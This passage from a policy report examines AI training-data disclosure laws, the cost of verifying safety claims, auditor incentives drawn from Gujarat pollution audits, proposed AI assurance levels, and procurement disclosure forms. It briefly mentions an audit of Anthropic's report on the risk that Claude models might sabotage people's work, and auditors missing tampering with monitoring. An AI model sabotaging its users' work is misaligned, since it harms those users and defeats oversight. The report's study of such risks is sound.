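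OpenAI told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018, but told Europeans that its crawled data go back to 2013, two years before the company existed. There may be an innocent explanation, such as an older collection that OpenAI acquired later, but neither document gives one. Readers can spot the discrepancy only because OpenAI gave a date in both places. Vaguer wording, such as "over many years", would have hidden it.

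### Late summaries and middling grades

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, devised 242 checks for grading the training-data summaries that the EU requires. In January 2026, five months after the requirement took effect, they found only five summaries, none from a major developer. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies were delaying because the Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026.

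The dates fit that explanation. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is labelled version 1 and dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the researchers had found 80 summaries and graded 64 by December. They also believe 46 models still lack one, though they call that list preliminary.

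The threat of fines seems to have been more reliable at getting developers to publish summaries than at getting them to include detail. OpenAI's language models mostly get C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's mostly get C and D+. Google does slightly better on usefulness, with C. The best grades go to small developers such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that openness is much of what such developers offer, so they have less reason to withhold information.

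Even a completely accurate summary would leave out a lot, because the Commission asks whether a developer used a type of source but not how much of it. A company that licensed one archive ticks the same box as a company that licensed nearly all its data. The size bands are also too wide. Maynard found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model from Hugging Face both fall in the top band for text.

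The grades also cannot measure whether a summary is true, because the researchers have the documents but not the data. The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but the Commission has said it will not check whether a developer used specific works. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 companies by late August.

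### Why the model cannot settle the question

Shen and colleagues divide data transparency into levels according to what the developer discloses. At level 1, the developer only describes the data (1a) and how it obtained them (1b), including licences, consent and suppliers. At level 2, it gives access to the data by answering whether it used a particular document (2a), releasing a sample (2b) or releasing everything (2c).

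California and the EU require only level 1. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used a particular novel needs level 2a, which Shen and colleagues say no current policy requires. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) reports that an OpenAI lawyer argued against a similar duty at a hearing that December. The European Commission recommends that developers answer requests about particular websites, but developers can refuse.

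Outsiders can rarely learn much about the accuracy of a level 1 description by questioning the finished model. A model can learn from a book without ever repeating a sentence of it, so failing to extract the text doesn't prove that the book wasn't in the training data. Successful extraction can also mislead, because the same passage may appear on hundreds of websites. Researchers have shown that a model can even complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, by piecing together fragments.

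Completeness is even harder to check. In the terms used for software component lists, a researcher may be able to test precision by looking for signs that the model trained on a dataset the developer named. To test recall, the researcher has to guess which datasets the developer did not name and look for those too. Other facts leave no trace in the model, such as whether people consented to the use of their data or what the company paid the workers who labelled it.

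Authors can plant a "canary", a unique string of text, in their work before publishing it and later test whether a model has learned it. This could reveal a source that a developer left out of its summary, but the developer might remove the canaries before training, and canaries can't help with books already in the training data.

### An honest answer can bring a lawsuit

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may be better off breaking AB 2013 than obeying it. The legislature named no agency to enforce the law. The attorney general would probably have to rely on California's unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. Private citizens can sue only if the missing disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect penalties.

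An honest disclosure can give plaintiffs evidence for a copyright or privacy suit. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims about its training data. California would have to prove 600,000 violations of AB 2013 to impose the same amount in penalties.

Johnston points out that Anthropic's disclosure does not mention the pirated books revealed in litigation or the company's project to scan printed books in bulk. Anthropic could reply that a high-level summary need not name individual sources. The AI Accountability Lab likewise found in August that no European summary mentioned any data source at issue in current AI lawsuits. Either fear of lawsuits or the wish to protect trade secrets could explain these omissions, and the documents alone can't show which mattered more.

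In Europe the sums are closer. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined €1.5 billion, but only if the AI Office discovered that something was missing.

### xAI's case against the law

xAI sued California in December 2025, just before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, an argument that manufacturers had used successfully against the "DRC conflict free" label. It also argued that the law takes its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. Its third complaint was that terms such as "dataset" were too vague.

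In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's lawsuit against it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints his reasoning on speech and vagueness. Bernal treated the disclosures as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. California therefore has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. On vagueness, he noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease in its own complaint.

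The ruling is provisional. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, and wrote that the evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers. The summaries posted so far could help both sides. Companies have published them without naming their datasets, which makes it harder to argue that the law destroys trade secrets. But if California accepts such summaries as sufficient, it will find it harder to show that the law gives consumers useful information.

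xAI took the case to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records that the institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief supporting the law on 22 July. The two sides were still filing briefs in August.

### What a signature proves

Some engineers would rather rely on cryptography than on a company's wording. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are very long numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. A developer could sign a model before release as follows:

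1. The developer's software computes a digital fingerprint of every file in the model. Changing one character in a file gives it a completely different fingerprint.
2. The software lists the fingerprints, adds any statement that the developer wants to make, and uses the private key to sign the whole list.
3. A customer downloads the model, computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the list.
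4. The customer's software uses the public key to confirm that the matching private key produced the signature.

If both checks succeed, the customer has the same files the signer had, and nobody has changed the statement. The customer must also know whose key made the signature, usually from a certificate issued by an organisation that has checked the signer's identity. Someone who stole the private key could produce equally valid signatures.

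A signature on the statement "We trained this model only on licensed data" will pass both checks whether or not the statement is true. Smugglers in the eastern DRC exploited the same gap when they attached genuine tags to ore from unapproved mines.

A signature makes a claim harder to disown. If Meta had signed both texts it called version 1.1 of its safety framework, anyone with the older copy could have proved it was authentic.

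SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of standards that reduces the need to trust a publisher's word about how it made a program. At the first level, the publisher only has to provide a record of the build. At the second, the service that built the program signs the record. At the third, the service must also prevent its users from forging one. The record ties a program to particular source code, but that code may be dangerous. A similar record for an AI model could list the fingerprints of its training files, but a reader couldn't tell from a fingerprint whether a file was a pirated novel.

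Content Credentials are signed statements of origin for pictures, video and audio, based on a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or an AI image generator attaches a signed record of how it made a file, and editing software can add to it. If someone photographs a printed AI image, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph, and viewers may wrongly conclude that the scene was real. Taking a screenshot can also remove the record, so a picture without one is not necessarily suspect.

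There seem to be few reliable figures on how many files carry signed statements of origin, or how often those statements are wrong. Their use may grow quickly in Europe, where providers must now mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Content Credentials are one way to mark content, but the duty covers a model's output, not its training data.

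Shen and colleagues discuss methods that would reveal more about training. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its whole dataset before training, then produce a mathematical proof that every step used only those data. This would address the problem of completeness, which outsiders can't solve by questioning the model. But such proofs need to become much more efficient, and they depend on exact matches, so a search for a newspaper article could miss a copy with one word changed. They also can't show that anyone had permission to use the data.

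### Mistakes that developers inherit

A developer can sign an honest statement and still be wrong, because much of its data comes from other people. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of datasets, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites omitted licences more than 70 per cent of the time and had licence error rates above 50 per cent. The sites may have improved since, but a developer that copied licence information from them in good faith could easily have misinformed its readers.

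In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) traced the ancestry of 15 families of AI models released between 2023 and 2025. They worked by hand from technical reports and recorded 2,778 links between models, datasets, tests and websites, some nine steps away from the finished model. A second researcher checked a sample of 285 links and almost always classified them the same way. The maps are incomplete because the team used only one document for each item.

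The largest map, with 681 items, is for OLMo 3, which its developers call "fully open". The map for OpenAI's GPT-4 has 38 items, probably because OpenAI disclosed less and not because the model had a simpler origin. All the maps except the smallest contained some unnamed sources, including the maps of models that their developers described as open.

OLMo 3's developers avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the restrictions in Llama's licence. But they trained OLMo 3 on questions from a public dataset, and some of those questions came from another dataset whose creators had used Llama to rewrite them. Hong and colleagues describe this as a potential licence violation. A truthful statement about the developers' own choices would therefore have been misleading about the model's origins.

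AI developers may not know where their training data comes from much better than a phone maker knows where its tin comes from. A developer's records may stop at the name of a dataset that someone else assembled. A company can also train on its own models' output without noticing. Anthropic accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on web text that Claude 3 had written, and discovered this after the new model repeated the old one's false statements.

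## What does it cost to check a safety claim, and who can do it?

Checking a claim in a safety report can cost anything from a few cents to more than a million dollars. The cheapest checks show only that a report covers a topic. An outsider needs access to find out whether a developer ran its tests as described, and the developer can refuse to give it. Even with access, an auditor who depends on the developer for work has a reason to write what the developer wants to read. An experiment in India measured the effect of this dependence.

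### What each kind of claim costs to check

Anyone can check whether a system card has a section on biological risk. Mamirov and colleagues used software to do this kind of scoring for less than six cents a model.

Checking a test score means running the test again, which outsiders can do if the model and the test are both public. The price depends heavily on the model. In *EarthVerse* (2026), the cost of running one test of scientific work on natural hazards for each of ten models ranged from $43 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to $3,272 for Claude Fable 5. One run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars with a leading model, according to *EarlyEval* (2026).

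Testing many models is more expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) describes an independent project that spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine sets of tasks. The project later added more runs, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) counted 242 in total, which cost about $46,000, or $190 each. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that many academic groups cannot afford independent testing at such prices. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis have taken over some of the work, but they publish only part of what they learn.

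An outsider who doesn't know the developer's settings may have to pay for several attempts to check a score. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a project that ran identical tasks with different set-ups and found that the most expensive cost 33 times as much as the cheapest. If developers published their settings, outsiders could check scores more cheaply and reliably.

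No one can check an unpublished internal test from outside. Auditors would need to see the logs, talk to the staff and repeat some of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an audit this deep would take months and cost $1 million or more. The audit would cover many claims at once, so the cost per claim would be much lower.

The hardest claim to check is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers get a model to plan a cyberattack, they know it can do at least that much, but if they fail, they may simply have prompted it badly. More testing can make the claim more believable but can't prove it, however much a buyer spends.

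| Claim | How to check it | Approximate cost | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The card covers biological risk | Software searches the text | Under six cents a model | Anyone |
| A released model gets the reported score | Run the test again | $40 to $3,300 for one test | Anyone with the money, if the test is public |
| The developer ran an internal test as described | Inspect logs, interview staff, repeat a sample | $1 million or more for a whole audit | Auditors whom the developer lets in |
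| The model has no dangerous ability | Keep looking for one | No upper limit | Nobody can be certain |

### Why auditors please the companies that pay them

The strongest evidence on how to get honest audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants and sent the results to the state regulator.

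The rules were meant to keep auditors honest. The regulator could take away their certification for a false report, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row. But a plant that expected a bad report could hire someone else, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got more work. An auditor who had already agreed on the result with the plant had no reason to spend money on measurements.

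*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. An honest auditor who charged the full cost would have lost customers to auditors who made up the numbers.

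### Changing who hires the auditor

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 plants. They chose about half of them at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
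- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare how honestly auditors reported under each system.

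Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. The gap was especially wide for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit and re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest firms.

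The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few very dirty plants under the old system strongly affected the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

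The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also probably depend on one another, because lenient auditors still get more work if plants can choose them, even with some re-checks, and a plant can bribe any auditor it is assigned if nobody re-checks the readings.

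AI developers are harder to audit than these factories. Gujarat's auditors used standard methods to compare pollution with fixed limits, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat's regulator also had more power than California's attorney general has under SB 53. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 per cent of the plants.

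Random re-checks could still work well for test scores. Suppose a system card reports 100 scores on public tests, and each test costs $3,300 to repeat. Re-checking 20 of them at random would cost $66,000, and any one false score would have a 20 per cent chance of being caught. In the earlier example of a developer with an unwelcome result, a 20 per cent chance was enough to make honesty the best choice, provided buyers also rejected vague reports.

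### How random checks of food labels ended

US regulators used to check nutrition labels at random. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested 300 products from grocery shelves. For both vitamin A and vitamin C, 48 per cent of samples were outside the range that the rules allow. Shen and colleagues cite these results as a warning to people who want "nutrition labels" for AI.

The labels as a whole were much more accurate than that. In a 2008 review of food labelling, GAO reported that 87 per cent of the nutrients tested in 1994 were within the allowed range. Labels were 94 per cent accurate for fat and 93 per cent for calories, according to Deseret News' *Most Food Labels Are Accurate* (1994). Some of the mismatches may have come from the laboratories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Shoppers Judge a Snack by Its Label?* reported that the FDA acknowledged it was difficult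 to develop standard methods for measuring certain nutrients.

The FDA repeated the test in 1996 and found 91 per cent of nutrients within range. The failure rate for vitamin C had fallen from 48 to 12 per cent, but vitamin A and iron had hardly improved. The FDA then stopped random testing, and by 2008 it had no plans to resume. Officials told GAO that they lacked resources and had other priorities.

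The FDA kept testing some products, but inspectors often chose ones with obvious mistakes, such as a candy bar whose label listed no fat or sugar. Of 1,651 samples from 2000 to 2006, 24 per cent broke the rules, but because of how inspectors chose them, that figure cannot show how accurate ordinary labels were. The FDA could not give GAO any results for 2007 because the employee who analysed them had retired.

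Inspectors also did the easiest kind of check. An FDA report to Congress implied that they had examined more than 28,000 food labels for inaccurate nutrition information in 14 months. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that the inspectors had only checked whether each package had a nutrition panel (reported in Food Ingredients First, *CSPI FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling*, 2006). A state agency with too few staff could easily do the same with AI safety frameworks, checking that they cover California's ten topics but not whether what they say is true.

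Food labels do not seem to have become very inaccurate after random testing ended. *Comparison of Label and Laboratory Sodium Values in Popular Sodium-Contributing Foods*, a later study, found that most sodium labels were roughly accurate, and only 5 per cent of samples contained over 20 per cent more sodium than the label stated. But the study covered one nutrient in popular foods, so it can't replace a random sample of all labels.

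People outside the FDA can also challenge a food company's claims. Anyone can send a packet to a laboratory, and a competitor can sue over a misleading label, as the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola. Nobody outside an AI developer can do the same with a model that the developer uses only in-house.

The FDA may now be taking accuracy more seriously. In May 2025 it revised its instructions to inspectors for the first time since 2010 and put more emphasis on laboratory testing, according to Mérieux NutriSciences' *From Lab to Label*. Mérieux sells such tests, so it has an interest in telling food companies to expect more of them.

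### What an AI audit could establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe the costs as loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | Cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
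| AAL-2 | Months | Also samples of test logs and training data, records of decisions, and staff from several teams | $1 million or more | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, and internal messages about safety | Possibly several million dollars a year | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also the computer hardware, with unannounced inspections | Possibly several million dollars a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

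An AAL-1 auditor relies mostly on the company's own account of how it works, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the internal tests and can find out whether the company published only the favourable ones. This check would address one of the main weaknesses of system cards.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies invested in the methods. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates are very uncertain.

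Even the highest levels are mostly designed to catch deception, so an auditor who can confirm that a company has no secret models may still not know what its known models can do.

An audit of one product can also give a misleading picture of the company. The auditors might correctly approve a well-protected public chatbot while staff use a more dangerous model internally. Developers also change their systems so often that a correct finding can become misleading within weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to examine whole companies and findings to lapse when the conditions they depend on change.

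Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would probably get more work if companies adopted the plan. That is a reason to be careful with their cost estimates and optimistic timelines, but they are frank about how far current audits fall short.

### What outside evaluators have been able to see

In December 2025, most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few organisations got early access, rarely more than a few weeks before release, and some had only days to finish their tests. Experts told GAO that smelter auditors were sometimes short of time too.

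Evaluators rarely, if ever, saw training data or the inside of a model. They also seldom saw the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. Some faced strict limits on how many questions they could ask, or developers who changed the model halfway through the tests.

A few projects went further. METR reviewed the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI let outsiders comment on drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models.

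Charities and AI developers pay for most of the work of checking safety claims. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model, so the evaluator has a reason to soften bad findings. Paying auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, would therefore solve only part of the problem, because an AI developer can usually turn an evaluator away, while the Gujarat plants had to accept the auditor they were assigned.

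System cards give readers little help in judging the evaluators' work. Some name the outside organisation and summarise what it found, but others mention only that outside testing took place. Google DeepMind often refers to such tests without naming who ran them. Confidential contracts usually set what evaluators may examine and publish, so readers rarely see the terms. When a card reports that outside experts found no serious problems, readers may not be able to tell whether the experts tested the model thoroughly or had only three days with a restricted version.

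A developer could make such a statement far more useful by adding a sentence or two naming the evaluator, describing the access and time allowed, and stating who paid and whether the developer could block publication.

### Proposals for stronger checks

At the higher assurance levels, auditors would stay with a developer for years, follow major decisions as staff made them, and have the right to examine any system. At AAL-3, funding for the audits would have to come from outside the developer, such as from an insurer or a fund that a regulator manages.

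State officials could also do some of the checking. In a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and co-authors argue that California's early decisions about SB 53, including how detailed safety frameworks must be, will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. They also say that California needs to build its capacity to evaluate AI and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Their advice on detail matters most for the first few filings, because later ones are likely to copy them.

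An AAL-2 audit that cost $1 million would take 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue from the smallest company that faces SB 53's full requirements, and a smaller share from the others. But even an AAL-1 audit could be too expensive for a start-up, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some start-ups might decide not to launch a product as a result. Exempting small companies would avoid this, but a dangerous model from one of them could then go unaudited.

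Trained people may be scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety tests. METR has at most about 50 employees and Apollo Research about 20. There would not be enough auditors if every leading developer asked for a top-level audit now.

Secrecy is a more serious objection. An auditor who can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, could leak a product worth billions of dollars or put a dangerous tool in the wrong hands. Merging companies already handle similar risks by letting a small team read confidential files in a controlled room and keeping that team out of decisions where the knowledge would give someone an unfair advantage. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises under similar rules. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute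 have also tried software that lets each side keep its secrets during a test, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

These methods protect the developer, but the public still has to trust the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion and publish it. The auditor would then behave like Milgrom's sceptical buyer, and a developer would gain less by hiding a bad result.

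The remaining worry is regulatory capture, in which the people who oversee an industry come to serve its interests. The risk is particularly high in AI because few people have the necessary skills, and many of them move between developers, evaluators and government. Since working on the Carnegie report, one author has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Another author now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential risk summaries. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, though none of these moves shows that anyone's advice was biased.

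Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to hold auditors to account and bar bad ones. The United States set up a similar private body for financial auditors after Enron collapsed. Brundage and colleagues would leave the audits to private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts. The Department of Commerce had that problem when Congress told it to assess the conflict-minerals audits. But the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, so a government that is willing to pay can do some of the work itself.

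Rules of this kind can leave the main conflict of interest in place. After Enron, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. Illinois law will require auditors from 2028, and its system will be close to Gujarat's old one unless the state assigns the auditors or re-checks a sample of their work.

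## Can buyers make the reports better?

Customers have more immediate power over AI developers than auditors do, because a developer that turns away a customer loses a sale. Customers have successfully used this power to get other kinds of suppliers to hand over documents and accept audits, but there is much less evidence that the documents became more accurate.

Buyers can put more or less pressure on developers. A hospital choosing an AI model might simply ask each developer for a system card. It might score the cards and weigh the scores against price, or refuse to buy any model whose card is missing or vague. If it later found that a card was false, it could cancel the contract or sue. Developers can ignore a request at little cost, but they lose money if a buyer rejects their model or sues. However, in the earlier example of a developer with an unwelcome test result, lying became the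 cheapest choice when customers rejected vague reports without checking the others. A strict buyer therefore also needs a way to tell whether a report is true.

### What vendors write when cities ask

American local governments have mostly tried asking vendors for information. In 2023, state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which now has more than 600 public bodies as members. It wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that sell AI products to governments. The coalition keeps a public registry of completed forms, and in practice a vendor has to submit one to join the coalition or sell to its members.

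In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues graded the 39 forms vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each form separately on a three-point scale and then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for government.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top mark for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and 10 got the middle one. One vendor wrote only that its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Vendors that gave better answers named the kind of data, such as old project files from city permit offices, but rarely said which cities the files came from.

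Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no performance results. Most of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors' numbers were often hard to interpret. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without saying what the testers asked or what counted as a correct answer. No vendor reported results on a public set of test questions, so a city could not easily compare two products.

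Some vendors answered the form's performance question with a selling point, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in the time staff spend writing reports. In interviews, vendors often described the form as a way to stand out from competitors, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition encouraged this by making the registry a kind of marketplace, where the form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product.

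Publishing the forms also gave vendors a reason to leave things out. Several worried that competitors would read whatever they told a government, either in the registry or through a public records request. One said it would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". Dye described this drawback of disclosure, and it applied even to vendors who said they supported openness.

The coalition had made the form nearly compulsory, but its reviewers mainly checked whether the form was complete, not whether the answers were good. Some buyers also showed little interest in the harder questions. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that the programming did not matter, only whether the product solved the problem. That is a reasonable priority for a city with few technical staff, but it gives vendors little reason to describe their training data in detail.

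### Is a poor answer still useful?

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the form is more useful as the start of a conversation than as an assessment. Asked on the form about conditions in which its product performs badly, one vendor replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A reader learns almost nothing from that, but an official can reply with the city's own use and ask for results. Another vendor said it dealt with bias by requiring human review, so an official could ask who the reviewers are and what they look for.

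People on both sides thought such exchanges worked. A privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city and knew the question was not a trap. A vendor said sharing more had brought it better opportunities with state and local governments.

The argument is plausible, because a vendor risks less by telling one customer something in private than by publishing it. But the interviews cannot show whether the later answers were more accurate, and only the city that asked benefits, because the next city will find the same thin form in the registry and have to start again. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments could share their experiences with vendors, which would help. They also advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

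The study has two limits. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders, which may have made them more sympathetic to the form, although the scores are unfavorable. They interviewed only vendors with 200 employees or fewer. Larger developers may have better records and more lawyers, and it is hard to know which would affect their answers more.

### Making a report count towards the sale

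A buyer who scores reports gives suppliers a reason to write better ones than their competitors. The British government is well placed to do this because it spends about £255 billion a year with suppliers. In 2019 it issued guidance to its staff on how to evaluate modern slavery when comparing bids.

The study of 95 government suppliers' slavery statements, described earlier, began that same year, so the guidance had had little time to work. The researchers had started with 130 suppliers but could easily find statements from only 95. Even with government contracts, most of these companies published statements at or below the basic standard, and only Vodafone did better than basic on as many as four of the six topics. The researchers did not grade similar companies without government contracts, so they couldn't tell whether selling to the government had helped at all.

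They recommended that officials score each supplier's statement as part of its bid, instead of just checking that the supplier has a statement. In a made-up tender, two firms offer the same service, one for £10 million and the other for £10.2 million, and the government awards up to 60 marks for price. The cheaper firm gets all 60 and the other gets 58.8. If officials only check that both firms have a statement, the cheaper firm wins. If the statement carries five marks, and the cheaper firm gets one of them while its competitor gets four, the competitor wins by 62.8 to 61.

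A few marks can therefore matter a great deal in a close contest between similar products. They will matter less to a company choosing an AI model if one model is much better than the others at the work the company needs done.

The people awarding the marks also have to know what a good report looks like. If they reward the number of topics covered, bidders will cover more topics. The researchers would rather reward companies that admit gaps in their knowledge and set a date for filling them. A buyer of AI could likewise give marks to a developer that lists the tests it did not run. Otherwise a developer that admits a gap will score lower than one that doesn't mention it.

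Investors can also grade reports, and can vote against directors or sell their shares if they dislike what they read, but it is less clear that this has worked. The Australian pension funds' council, ACSI, graded only the first year of slavery statements, so its scores can't show whether pressure from investors improved later statements. Public criticism from researchers did little to make Australian clothing companies mention Uyghur forced labour, but those researchers had no contracts to withhold or shares to sell.

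### What happens when a gatekeeper can say no

The FDA also regulates medical devices. It doesn't buy them, but it can stop a device from being sold to any hospital in the country. According to FDA guidance, a December 2022 law requires manufacturers to submit security information, including an SBOM, when they seek permission to sell a "cyber device", broadly one with software that can connect to the internet.

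The FDA can refuse to consider an application that leaves out this cybersecurity information, although it did not refuse applications on those grounds alone until October 2023. *FDA final guidance explains its cybersecurity RTA policy for devices* (Al-Faruque, 2023) quotes an official who explained that this first check covers only whether the application is complete, not the quality of its contents.

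Accuracy gets less attention. Nastassia Tamari, who directs the FDA's work on device cybersecurity, told MedTech Dive that the agency "doesn't necessarily validate" that an SBOM is accurate, though manufacturers that fail to provide the right information could face enforcement. She said the main difficulty was inconsistent data. Manufacturers might write Windows 2000 as "Win 2K" or "Windows 2K", for example, and a computer searching for flaws under one name may not recognise the other.

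The agency has been building a tool to help its reviewers. According to FDA's *CDRH Software Bill of Materials Completeness and Vulnerability Scanner* (2025), a privacy assessment of the project, the tool checks that an SBOM has all the recommended fields and looks up its components in lists of known flaws. Medcrypt's *Navigating the 2026 FDA Cybersecurity Landscape* (2026) reports that reviewers now compare SBOMs with such lists, and that they become suspicious of the rest of the application if they find a flaw that the manufacturer's risk assessment doesn't mention. Medcrypt supplies data for the tool and sells advice to manufacturers, so it is well informed but has an interest in making the checks sound demanding.

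Looking up the components is a better check than counting filled-in fields, because it compares the manufacturer's list with outside information. But it can only catch flaws in listed components. If 12 of a device's 150 components have known flaws, a manufacturer that leaves those 12 off its list will have no flaws to explain. Medcrypt warns manufacturers not to "filter" their SBOMs before submitting them, which suggests that some are tempted. To catch omissions, the FDA would have to examine the software itself, as researchers did with the published Java SBOMs.

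### Reviewers who ask for more detail

FDA reviewers do seem to push manufacturers to be more specific. Christian Espinosa's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* analyses more than 30 letters in which the agency asked manufacturers for more information. The letters went to clients of Blue Goat Cyber, the company Espinosa runs, which helps manufacturers with their applications.

| Subject | Share of letters that raised it | Typical problem |
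|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 90% | Missing details, such as when support for a component ends |
| Security controls | 70% | General principles instead of specifications |
| Security testing | 70% | No information on the testers' independence, methods or results |
| Instructions for users | 70% | Nothing on how to set the device up securely or get updates |
| Risk assessment | 60% | No stated method or standard for acceptable risk |
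| Known software defects | 50% | A claim of no security issues instead of a list of defects |

Manufacturers rarely left out the software bill of materials (SBOM). Reviewers usually wanted more information about the components, and in one letter they questioned two components that were ten and sixteen years past the end of their useful life.

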